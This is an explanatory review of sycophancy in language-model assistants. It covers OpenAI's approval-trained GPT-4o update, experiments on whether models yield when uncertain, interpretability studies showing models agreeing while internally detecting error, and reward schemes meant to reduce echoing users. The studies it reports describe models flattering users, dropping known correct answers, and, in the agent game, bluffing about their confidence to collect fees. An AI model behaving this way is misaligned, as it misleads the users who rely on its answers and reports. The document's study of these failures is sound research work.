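The best-known case of training on user approval going wrong in a released product is an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI finished rolling out to ChatGPT users on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes, and believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

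User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the users who tried it liked it, and none of the company's release checks tested specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the users' response and released the update. Three days after completing the rollout, it began restoring the earlier version.

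OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the later account, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release checks and promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when users' ratings look good.

The episode is strong evidence that approval during both training and release can let a more sycophantic model through. It is weaker evidence about the thumbs ratings themselves, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It is also little evidence about whether assistants agree out of ignorance, since someone who wants support for an angry decision has not asked a question with a known answer.

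OpenAI added that ChatGPT's memory of a user can sometimes make sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. A profile can reveal what a user is likely to believe before she has said anything about the question, which makes her evidence less private.

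### Do assistants yield more when they are unsure?

If ignorance causes agreement, an assistant should agree with users more often on questions it is unsure about. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, giving seven models multiple-choice questions in medicine, economics and business.

1. They asked each ten-option question 100 times (50 times for OpenAI's GPT-5.4) and recorded how the answers varied.
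2. They asked it again with only four options, one of them correct.
3. They suggested a fifth option, always a wrong one, and asked the model to choose between that and its own answer.

They measured uncertainty by entropy, where p(a) is the share of attempts on which the model chose option a:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

H is 0 if the model gives the same answer every time and 1 if it divides its answers evenly between two options. The table shows how often models switched to the suggested option, with "certain" meaning H = 0.

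| Subject | GPT-5.4, certain | GPT-5.4, uncertain | Average of seven models, certain | Average of seven models, uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 16.6% | 18.1% | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 9.8% | 16.3% | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 5.5% | 21.9% | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 13.9% | 29.9% | 16.2% | 29.9% |

Models switched more often when they were uncertain. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.3 70B switched on 7% of the economics questions it was certain about and 77% of the others. But models also switched on questions they were certain about, and because there are many such questions, these switches can make up much of the total. GPT-5.4 was uncertain about only a tenth of the economics questions. By the figures in the table, about 70% of its switches in economics were on questions it had answered the same way every time. In business, where it was uncertain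 more often, the share was about 40%.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) found the same combination in eleven frontier models. Huang and Zhang replayed conversations about 760,000 times, with and without a line of pushback from the user. Pushback had an effect several times larger on questions where a model was close to undecided. But questions on which the model was certain accounted for about half of the total effect in the most affected cases.

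Guo and colleagues call switching under certainty "pure sycophancy", but some of it may be neither an attempt to please nor a departure from what the model knows. A model can be consistently wrong, and the researchers did not separate its correct answers from its mistakes. The standard wording also only asked the model to consider another option, without claiming that anyone believed it. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) reports that models shown a wrong answer with no named source still abandoned 52–70% of the correct answers to which they had given a probability above 99%. There was nobody to please in that condition, so models must also be reacting to the text itself.

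That experiment simulated group pressure, and initial confidence poorly predicted which answers would change, with a median score of 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), initial confidence was higher for answers that survived persuasion than for those that changed in GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, but lower in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. Uncertainty therefore makes yielding more likely in most of the models tested, but by very different amounts.

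### When agreement is justified

An honest assistant should also defer more when it is unsure, because a user's opinion is evidence. Suppose an assistant thinks the chance that B is right, rather than A, is 60%. A user who is right about such questions 70% of the time says A. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A is right becomes

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.61

The assistant should now say A. If it had been 95% sure of B, the same remark would have raised the chance of A from 5% to only 11%, and it should stay with B. We would therefore expect both a pandering quack and an honest, open-minded adviser to yield more when uncertain, as Guo and colleagues found that models do.

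In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) separate sycophancy from treating an opinion as evidence. They ask a model for a probability in three versions of the same problem: one with no opinion, one in which a named third party gives an opinion, and one in which the user gives that same opinion. They attribute the model's shift in response to the third party to treating the opinion as evidence, and they count any further shift when the user holds the opinion as sycophancy.

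Take a negotiation over a used car, in which the buyer has just raised her offer. Suppose a model puts the chance of a deal at 50% before the new offer. It estimates that buyers raise their offers in 60% of negotiations that succeed and 30% of those that fail. Bayes' rule then gives

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.67

Suppose the model's estimate of the chance of a deal is 65%. The estimate rises to 72% if the prompt adds that Emma expects a deal, and to 80% if the user says "I expect a deal". Atwell and colleagues measure these changes in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so a given change in percentage points counts for more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. The log-odds of the three estimates are 0.62, 0.94 and 1.39. Emma's opinion raises the log-odds by about 0.33. The user's opinion raises them by a further 0.44, which is the excess agreement.

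The study applied this method to forecasts of how conversations would end and to moral and cultural judgements. GPT-4o-mini moved 0.32 toward a third party's opinion, and only 0.075 further when the opinion was the user's. Starting from 50%, it would move to 58% for a third party and just under 60% for the user, so most of its apparent sycophancy was a response it would have made to anyone. The extra shift for Claude Haiku 4.5 was 0.069. Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, moved slightly away from the third party but 0.62 toward the user.

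The comparison assumes that the user knows no more than Emma. If the user took part in the negotiation, the user's opinion deserves more weight than Emma's, and some of the excess is justified. The comparison may also understate sycophancy, because mentioning only Emma's view may hint that the user shares it. Part of the response to Emma would then be sycophancy as well.

Atwell and colleagues also measure how far each answer lies from the Bayesian result, 67% in the example. This is a less useful test of deference, because the 67% leaves out everyone's opinion, so giving any weight to one can count as an error. By this measure, agreeing with the user made models less accurate when they had already overreacted to the evidence and mostly more accurate when they had underreacted, an improvement the researchers correctly describe as right for the wrong reason.

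The distinction is simpler for questions with a known answer. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) counts a model as yielding without support when it drops a correct answer although the user has offered no new information, and as updating rationally when it corrects a wrong answer after seeing relevant evidence. Training a model to yield less can also make it worse at correcting itself, as the paper's title indicates.

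### Abandoning correct answers

Sharma and colleagues found clear cases of 2023 assistants agreeing with users against what they knew. They chose 15 famous poems whose authors each assistant could name, then asked the assistant to analyze each poem while crediting it to the wrong poet. Claude 2 correctly named John Donne as the author of "Song" but went along with a user who credited it to Sylvia Plath. When users asked "Are you sure?", assistants often dropped correct answers, even when they had said they were highly confident, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

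Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025), in *PARROT*, report figures that can be used to estimate how much of this could be due to lucky guessing. They asked 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions, first plainly and then with a false claim from a supposed expert, such as an experienced physician. GPT-4, released in 2023, was right 72% of the time on the plain questions and 18% after the false claim. On 54% of all questions, it replaced a correct answer with the expert's wrong one.

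Suppose GPT-4 either knew an answer or guessed at random among the four options. Its 72% accuracy then means that it knew about 63% of the answers and guessed another 9% correctly. Even if it abandoned every correct guess, it must also have abandoned about 45 of every 63 answers it knew, so ignorance cannot explain most of its switches away from correct answers.

Celebi and colleagues conclude that models comply most where they are least certain, but one of their own examples suggests otherwise. In international law, they report that an expert's false claim succeeded on 94% of questions, although accuracy without the claim was 85%. The claim must therefore have changed a correct answer to a wrong one on at least 79% of the questions. In elementary mathematics, the false claim succeeded on 43%.

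More accurate models are not necessarily better at resisting wrong suggestions. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) added wrong suggestions to a set of exercises and found that a model's resistance was only weakly related to its performance without them. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best performers without suggestions, but became highly vulnerable when the wrong answer came with reasoning that another model had written.

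Pushback can also correct mistakes, so its overall effect depends on how often models abandon right answers and how often they fix wrong ones. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two small models switched to a wrong answer after pushback in 42% and 43% of the cases where they had been right, and to the correct answer in only 12.5% and 14% of the cases where they had been wrong. At similar rates, a model that starts out right on 80 of 100 questions would lose about 34 correct answers and gain two or three.

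The gap narrows in larger models. A follow-up with eight models, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), found that the two rates were about equal at 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is still a small size. This contradicted the study's prediction that the gap would persist at every scale. Even at equal rates, pushback lowers a good model's accuracy, because the model has more correct answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. If both rates are 10% and the model starts with 80 correct answers out of 100, it loses eight and gains two.

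### What happens inside the model

A model that answers correctly when asked neutrally may still fail to retrieve the answer once a user has given an opinion. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, looked for the point at which this happens. They gave seven models of about 7 billion parameters a multiple-choice question along with a user's wrong opinion. The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average, and each did so at least 46.6% of the time. Two of the seven, OPT and Pythia, had no preference training, so training on approval cannot be the only source of agreement.

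A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can estimate which answer it would give if it stopped at any one of them. In Llama 3.1 8B, neither the right answer nor the user's had a clear lead in the early layers. The right answer pulled ahead around layers 16 to 19 when the user gave no opinion, but when the user did give one, the user's answer pulled ahead instead and the right answer never gained a strong lead. When Wang and colleagues altered the model's internal activity at the critical layers, the model agreed with the user less often, which suggests that this activity helps cause the agreement.

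"Overridden" is therefore slightly misleading. The model knows the answer by the behavioural test, but the user's opinion seems to keep that knowledge from becoming a preference. The model is more like an expert confused by the question than one who decides to lie.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) makes the stronger claim that models detect an error even as they agree with it. In twelve models, a small set of components carried a signal that a statement was wrong, both when the model judged the statement by itself and when a user pressed it to agree. Disabling these components in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81% while factual accuracy stayed at about 70%, so the signal had evidently been reducing agreement. Further training made two models much less sycophantic but left the signal about as detectable as before, so the training probably changed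 how the models used the signal.

Pandey's result is compatible with that of Wang and colleagues, since a model can detect that a claim is false without that information determining its answer. Both results fit poorly with the idea that models agree only out of ignorance.

Measures of what a model knows also do little to predict when it will agree. *The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026) used the internal activity of three small models to estimate how strongly each leaned toward the truth under a neutral prompt. These estimates predicted later agreement only slightly better than chance, with scores of 0.53 to 0.58. If models agreed mostly out of ignorance, a good measure of knowledge should predict agreement better than this, but a poor measure would still predict it badly.

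In models that reason at length before answering, agreement may develop during the reasoning. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) tried to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would side with the user. Predictions made at the end of the prompt were right 55–68% of the time, and accuracy rose by 8 to 18 percentage points as the reasoning went on. Testing what such a model knows before the conversation may therefore reveal little about whether it will side with the user.

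### How often current assistants yield

On factual questions, newer and larger assistants yield far less often than older or smaller ones. In Celebi and colleagues' test, GPT-5 adopted the false expert claim on 4% of questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on no more than 11%, GPT-4 on 80%, and the tiny Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 94%. In Guo and colleagues' test, the more recent GPT-5.4 switched its answer on 7% of economics questions, 12% and 17% of questions in the two medical sets, and 20% of business questions.

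GPT-5.4's higher figures don't mean that it is more sycophantic than GPT-5. Guo and colleagues used harder questions, required an immediate answer and explicitly invited the model to reconsider. Huang and Zhang found that changing only the kind of pushback can reorder the models. The models' ranking when users asserted the opposite answer was almost unrelated to their ranking when users merely expressed doubt. Models that change their answers equally often can also behave differently. One model worked through the problem again and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without showing any work.

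Advice shows no comparable improvement. Among the 54 other models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested, the first few favoured the user's leaning somewhat less than later ones did. Since 2024 this tendency has increased only slightly, and the increase could be chance (p = 0.136). Even if it is real, at that rate models would take about ten years to become as one-sided as the version they instructed to be more sycophantic.

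Models have become much better at defending facts, but the balance of their advice has hardly changed. This is probably because companies can train and test a model against the correct answer to a factual question, while the right balance is harder to specify. Tests that count changed answers also miss this kind of agreement, because an assistant can support a mistaken user without endorsing anything false, as in Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle.

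### Predictions that remain untested

These experiments do not test the central prediction of Hörner and Onuchic, which concerns assistants that compete for approval without seeing the rater's evidence. A direct test would train two models, only one of which has access to a source, on raters' choices between them. The researchers would first ask the raters what answers they expected and keep those expectations from the models. If the theory is right, the model with the source should stay truthful, and any shift toward what raters expect should appear only in the other model's errors.

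The theory also predicts that the rarest answers will not be among those errors when true answers cluster strongly. A model without preference training may show the same pattern because common answers appear more often than rare ones in its training data. A convincing test would compare the errors before and after preference training.

Varying an assistant's reputation would be a sharper test, because reputation should not affect what a model has learned from text. If two assistants are equally ignorant, the one with the better reputation should make more cautious errors. To test this, researchers would need to train copies of one model under different names and show raters the names. Comparing a famous assistant with an obscure one would not isolate the effect of reputation, because the famous one is probably also the better model. Telling a finished model that it is famous would not be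 enough either, because training would never have rewarded it for acting on its reputation.

The benchmark also predicts that a poorly informed user is more likely to identify the true answer with certainty when that answer is unusual. If her estimate of the date can be off by 50 years, she becomes certain 50% of the time for a house built in 1900 but only 25% of the time for one built in 1850. For a user whose estimate is never off by more than 5 years, the figures are 95% and 90%. Researchers could test this by giving users of different expertise the same pairs of answers and recording which true answers they recognise.

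## Changing how approval is given

If an assistant wins more approval by echoing its users than by telling them what it knows, training on that approval will make it echo them more. A company could change what earns approval, what it asks the assistant to report, or what the assistant knows about the user when answering. The table shows how far each idea has progressed.

| Change | Theory | Trials on language models |
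|---|---|---|
| Favour the less expected of two equally credible answers | Proved to work in a contest between an expert and a quack | None of the rule itself, though some trials rewarded rarer answers |
| Reward admissions of ignorance | Proved to help if someone can check whether the question had an answer | None of that check, though researchers have trained models to state their confidence accurately |
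| Ask for the adviser's evidence and his prediction of others' views separately | Proved for employment contracts and surveys | A related method, on five small models |
| Let a reputation build up over repeated use | Proved not to produce complete honesty in a two-round game | One model has played the game |
| Hide the user's opinion | Follows from the model of Hörner and Onuchic | Several methods |

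### Favouring the less expected answer

In Hörner and Onuchic's equilibrium, the chooser favours the more unexpected of two dates only when she thinks the two advisers are equally likely to be the expert. Favouring it then makes her no worse off, and it removes the quack's reason to keep saying 1850.

If she overdoes it and always picks the more unexpected of two plausible dates, the quack stops saying 1850, which now never wins. Any date up to 1825 or from 1875 onwards gives him a 25% chance against an honest expert, so he names only those dates. Suppose one adviser then says 1860 and the other 1890, and both dates fit her estimate. She should conclude that the first is the expert, because a quack would not say 1860, but her rule makes her pick the second. She finds the expert 75% of the time, no more often than if she tossed a coin whenever both dates were plausible and the quack always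 said 1850. If she favoured unexpected dates even when they did not fit her estimate, the quack could say 1900 and win almost every time.

A company faces the same danger if it adds a fixed bonus for less expected answers to the reward. In the two-answer example, an ignorant assistant's guess of A beats its guess of B in 62% of comparisons, so the reward model scores A 0.49 points higher. A bonus of 0.49 for B cancels the difference, and the assistant keeps saying A 70% of the time. With a bonus of 1 and strong training (β = 10), it would say B about 99% of the time, although B is right on only 30% of these questions. The correct bonus also depends on the raters. If their private signals were right 90% of the time instead of 80%, it would be 0.66. The bonus should also apply only to guesses, so the company needs a way to recognise them.

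*Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) recommends limiting the influence of extreme reports, which sounds like the opposite advice. It considers a user with a single AI adviser that reports truthfully with a known probability and may otherwise say anything. The user therefore prepares for the worst case, in which the adviser is trying to harm her. Her best policy is to take reports within a "trust region" at face value and to treat any more extreme report as if it lay at the region's edge.

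Suppose an adviser knows whether A or B is right, tells the truth 80% of the time and otherwise lies. The user has only her prior of 70% for A, and she can adjust her decision by degrees. If the adviser claims to be certain of A, she should act as if A had a 90% chance of being right. If it claims to be certain of B, she should act as if B had a 63% chance.

With two possible answers, such an adviser is useful only if it is honest more than half the time. With more answers, the threshold can be much lower. If ten answers are equally likely, and the adviser is honest 20% of the time and lies the rest of the time, the answer it names is still twice as likely to be right as one picked at random.

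The two recommendations are compatible because Hörner and Onuchic's is about whom the chooser should reward, while Dworczak and Smolin's is about how far the user should act on what she hears. When 1850 and 1900 are both plausible, the chooser can reward the adviser who said 1900 while still believing that each date has a 50% chance of being right, so she should not risk everything on 1900.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

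In a head-to-head contest, a quack who admits his ignorance tells the chooser that his rival is the expert, so he loses. As shown earlier, promising to reward this admission would not help her find the expert more often. But a company that scores answers one at a time does not have to run such a contest.

*I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2020) examines why experts who care about their reputation are reluctant to admit ignorance. In the paper's model, experts are either competent or incompetent, and a question may or may not be answerable. A competent expert learns the answer if there is one. For example, a competent scientist asked whether a chemical is harmful can read the research and may discover that it does not settle the matter. An incompetent expert learns neither the answer nor whether the question has one.

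Suppose half of all experts are competent, half of all questions are answerable, and each question has two equally likely answers. If they were all honest, competent experts would say "I don't know" half the time and incompetent experts would always say it. That answer would lower the client's estimate of the expert's chance of being competent from 50% to 33%.

Checking whether the answer was right does not make this honesty stable. An expert who guesses correctly looks certain to be competent, because the client expects only informed experts to answer. If he guesses wrongly, she learns that he was uninformed, but an admission would have told her that too, so her estimate is again 33%. On average, guessing earns him a reputation of 67% and admitting ignorance 33%. (This relies on a restriction that Backus and Little place on strategies and beliefs. Without it, the client might think worse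 of a wrong guess than of an admission.)

Checking whether the question was answerable works better. A competent expert who found no answer can safely admit it, because the check will show that the question was unanswerable. An incompetent expert takes a risk either way, since he may admit ignorance when competent experts know the answer, or answer a question that nobody can. In this example, all competent experts are honest in equilibrium and incompetent ones guess half the time. Incompetent experts would always guess if at least two thirds of questions were answerable, and would never guess if no more than one third were. Backus and Little likewise find that experts have more reason to guess when questions are more likely to be answerable.

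They suggest that decision makers consult several experts, or employ someone who knows enough about research methods to judge which claims are credible. The equivalent for an AI assistant might be to have a rater check whether the documents the assistant searched contain the answer. The rater could do this without judging which of two answers sounds better.

Checking correctness can also encourage admissions if the examiner fixes the penalty for a wrong answer in advance. Consider a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Someone who is 70% sure of A should always guess. If a wrong answer costs three points, the average score for guessing is

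0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2

so he should admit that he doesn't know. With this penalty, a guess pays only if he is more than 75% sure. Backus and Little's client has no such penalty available, because she can only form an opinion of the expert, and a wrong guess reveals no more than an admission does.

Examiners can apply this penalty only when they know the correct answers, but companies rely on approval most when they don't know them. The penalty also works properly only if the assistant's confidence is accurate. On a set of mathematics questions in *The Confidence Game*, a language model's average stated confidence was 82%, but it answered only 73% correctly. A model this overconfident would still guess on some questions where the penalty should deter it. In *Rewarding Doubt* (2025), Bani-Harouni and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to state their confidence more accurately.

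### Asking for two reports

Prendergast concluded that a boss who pays a worker for agreeing with her own estimate may have to give up incentive pay to keep him honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) prove in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can get her both effort and honesty.

A contract with two reports shows how this can work. The earlier worker's research points to 10, but he has heard that his boss thinks the answer is 4. Suppose the two numbers deserve equal weight in predicting her estimate. If he makes a single report, he says 7, and she cannot tell whether his research pointed to 7 or he was accommodating her. If she asks for both numbers, she can average them herself and pay him according to how close the average comes to her estimate. He earns as much as before, and she learns that his research pointed to 10. He gains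 nothing by shading that number, but he would earn the same by reporting 8 and 6, which also average 7. The contract would need a further reward to make him strictly prefer the truth.

The Bayesian Truth Serum also collects two reports, an answer and a prediction of the others' answers. Dražen Prelec proposed it for surveys in 2004, and Mytsyk and colleagues applied it to groups of 64 responses from one model. If a response gives answer a, its score is

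ln(x̄ₐ / ȳₐ) + Σₖ x̄ₖ ln(yₖ / x̄ₖ)

Here x̄ₖ is the share of the group that gave answer k, yₖ is the share predicted in this response, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of the group's predictions. The first term rewards answers that are more common than predicted, and the second rewards accurate predictions.

In the earlier example, every response predicts that 20% will say "false", and 30% do. Under the first term, "false" scores ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.41 and "true" scores ln(0.7/0.8) = −0.13. The second term subtracts 0.03 from each response's score because its prediction is slightly wrong. It would have subtracted 0.32 for a prediction of 5% and nothing for a prediction of 30%.

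Honest answers tend to be more common than predicted because each response's own conclusion is evidence about what the others will conclude. Suppose that, without pressure from the user, a model says "false" either 30% or 70% of the time, with equal probability, depending on the question. A response that concludes "false" should predict that 58% of the others will say "false", and one that concludes "true" should predict 42%. If 70% say "false", the group's average prediction is about 53%, so "false" earns a bonus. In a large honest group, a response that concludes "false" and says so scores 0 on average over both terms. If it says "true" to please the user, it scores −0.29.

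The theory assumes that there is an honest answer behind every response, and that a sycophantic response replaces it with the user's view. Mytsyk and colleagues found responses like this, where the reasoning supported one answer and the last line gave the opposite. But in the models that Wang and colleagues examined, a user's opinion could keep the model from ever clearly favoring the right answer. Then the reward may have no honest answer to bring out.

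Mytsyk and colleagues prove that honesty earns more than sycophancy in large groups, but they also leave open whether training will reach honesty. If all 64 responses repeat the user's view and confidently predict that the others will too, every response scores zero, so the scores provide no signal for changing the responses. If every response gave the opposite of its honest answer, the group would score as well as an honest one.

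The fall in changed answers from 23% to 4% comes from a single training run of a 3-billion-parameter model, tested on 100 questions. Of the four other small models, three showed little change on these questions. The fourth, Phi-3, improved, but the researchers had to use the correct answers to choose which version to test, because the automatic rule picked one that ignored the question. In a separate test with five-turn conversations, all five models resisted pressure for longer, and the improvement was statistically significant for three of them.

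Training on the first term alone made the model converge on one answer. Training on the second term alone, which ignores the response's own answer, still reduced changes of answer by 14 percentage points, compared with 19 for the full score. The researchers cannot explain this result, and it weakens their conjecture that sycophancy falls because rarer answers earn a higher reward.

Even when the method works, it brings the model's answers closer to the model's beliefs, which may be false. It would not give an ignorant assistant any knowledge or any reason to admit its ignorance, but it would remove the incentive to fit its guess to the user's opinion.

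### Letting a reputation build up

Repeated use can give an adviser a reason to answer well, because a bad answer may lose him future business. In Joel Sobel's 1985 theory, an adviser may communicate more honestly over repeated dealings to build credibility. *The Confidence Game* cites this result but shows that a similar concern for the future can leave an AI agent overstating its confidence.

A user has two tasks, one after the other, and can do each herself or delegate it to the agent for a fee. Before each task, the agent learns whether its chance of success is high or low, then reports to her that it is high or that it is low. It collects the fee whenever she delegates, even if it fails. She doesn't know how able the agent is, or whether it is honest and always reports truthfully or strategic and wants fees. If she does the task herself, she learns nothing about how the agent would have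 done.

Suppose a completed task is worth 10 to her, doing it herself costs her 4, and the fee is 1. She should delegate if the agent's chance of success is above 70%. If she believed every report, she would blame bad luck whenever an agent reported confidence and then failed, so a strategic agent could bluff without damaging its reputation. Honest reporting by every agent is therefore not an equilibrium.

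How often a strategic agent bluffs depends on how much a failure would cost it. The following holds for a user who delegates only after a confident report:

- If the agent's reputation is good enough to survive a failure, it always claims high confidence, however much it cares about the future.
- If a failure would cost it her trust but a success would not, it weighs one fee against the other. Suppose a hard task succeeds 15% of the time. A bluff earns today's fee but has an 85% chance of losing tomorrow's. If today's fee is worth more to the agent than 85% of tomorrow's, it always bluffs. If today's fee is worth less than that, it bluffs only some of the time.

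In the second case, a patient agent bluffs more often the more the user trusts it. An agent may also understate its confidence, but only if the user thinks honest agents are in the minority.

The researchers had a language model play the agent and told it its chance of success on each task, so false reports could not be honest mistakes. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It bluffed only 72% of the time in situations where the theory predicts it would always bluff, apparently because it underestimated how willing the user was to delegate.

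The model also inflated its confidence on real mathematics questions, where it had to estimate its own chance of being right. Its stated confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10 percentage points when the researchers simply asked for it, and by 19 points in the game. When it stated at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% of the time inside it. The model's incentives came from the description of the game, not from training on users' approval, and a formula played the user. The experiment shows that a model can misstate its confidence when doing so earns fees, but it doesn't show that ordinary use would teach a model to do this.

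The researchers calculate that a user who trusted the model's reports would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. About 71% of that loss would remain even if she knew exactly how the agent chose its reports. If the agent claims high confidence on most hard tasks as well as nearly all easy ones, scepticism won't help her tell which kind she is facing.

Better feedback might help users judge which advisers deserve a good reputation. *The Confidence Game* describes a pilot study by Doula and colleagues in which 180 participants received feedback on every item and a score for their own decisions. The feedback and scoring roughly halved how often participants accepted wrong recommendations without checking. Users who get no feedback on the truth have little basis for judging an adviser, as in Ottaviani and Sørensen's case of an evaluator who never learns the answer.

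### Keeping the user's opinion out

If a user tells an assistant everything she knows about a question, a quack can use that to produce a plausible answer. Similarly, Dworczak and Smolin's user does best never to disclose her private information to the AI, because a hostile adviser could use it against her.

A system can remove the user's opinion from a prompt before the assistant processes it. Dubois and colleagues (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, rewrote users' assertions as neutral questions, so that "I think this house dates from 1870" might become "When was this house built?" According to Mytsyk and colleagues, this reduced sycophancy more than instructing the model not to be sycophantic. They also report that Hong and colleagues (2025) got a comparable improvement by putting the prompt in the third person.

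Another approach leaves the opinion in the prompt and trains the model to disregard it. In a method Wei and colleagues introduced in 2023, a company adds made-up user opinions to questions and trains the model to give the correct answer regardless. Mytsyk and colleagues applied it to the model they had trained with the Bayesian Truth Serum. The share of changed answers fell from 24% to 1%, and accuracy under pressure rose by 22 percentage points, compared with 13 for their own method. It also used about one eightieth of the computing power. But it requires somebody to know the correct answers.

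A company can also keep the user's opinion from influencing the vote by giving separate raters a neutral version of the question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comparison of datasets suggests this would help most with questions about morals and relationships.

Hiding the user's opinion from the assistant discards evidence, since users are often right. In the earlier example, an assistant that was 60% sure of B should have switched to A, with 61% confidence, after hearing that a user who is right 70% of the time favored A. An assistant that hasn't seen her opinion will say B. If it also says that it is only 60% sure, she can combine the two opinions herself and also reach 61% for A. But if it exaggerates its confidence to 90%, she will put the chance of A at only 21% and switch to B.

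Facts are harder to leave out than opinions. If the user says the house looks like it was built in 1870 because of its windows, the assistant needs the information about the windows, but that information may suggest which date she has in mind.

Even complete secrecy about a user only prevents an adviser from echoing beliefs particular to her. An uninformed adviser can still repeat what most people believe, as did the adviser that most of the students in York and Southampton initially chose.
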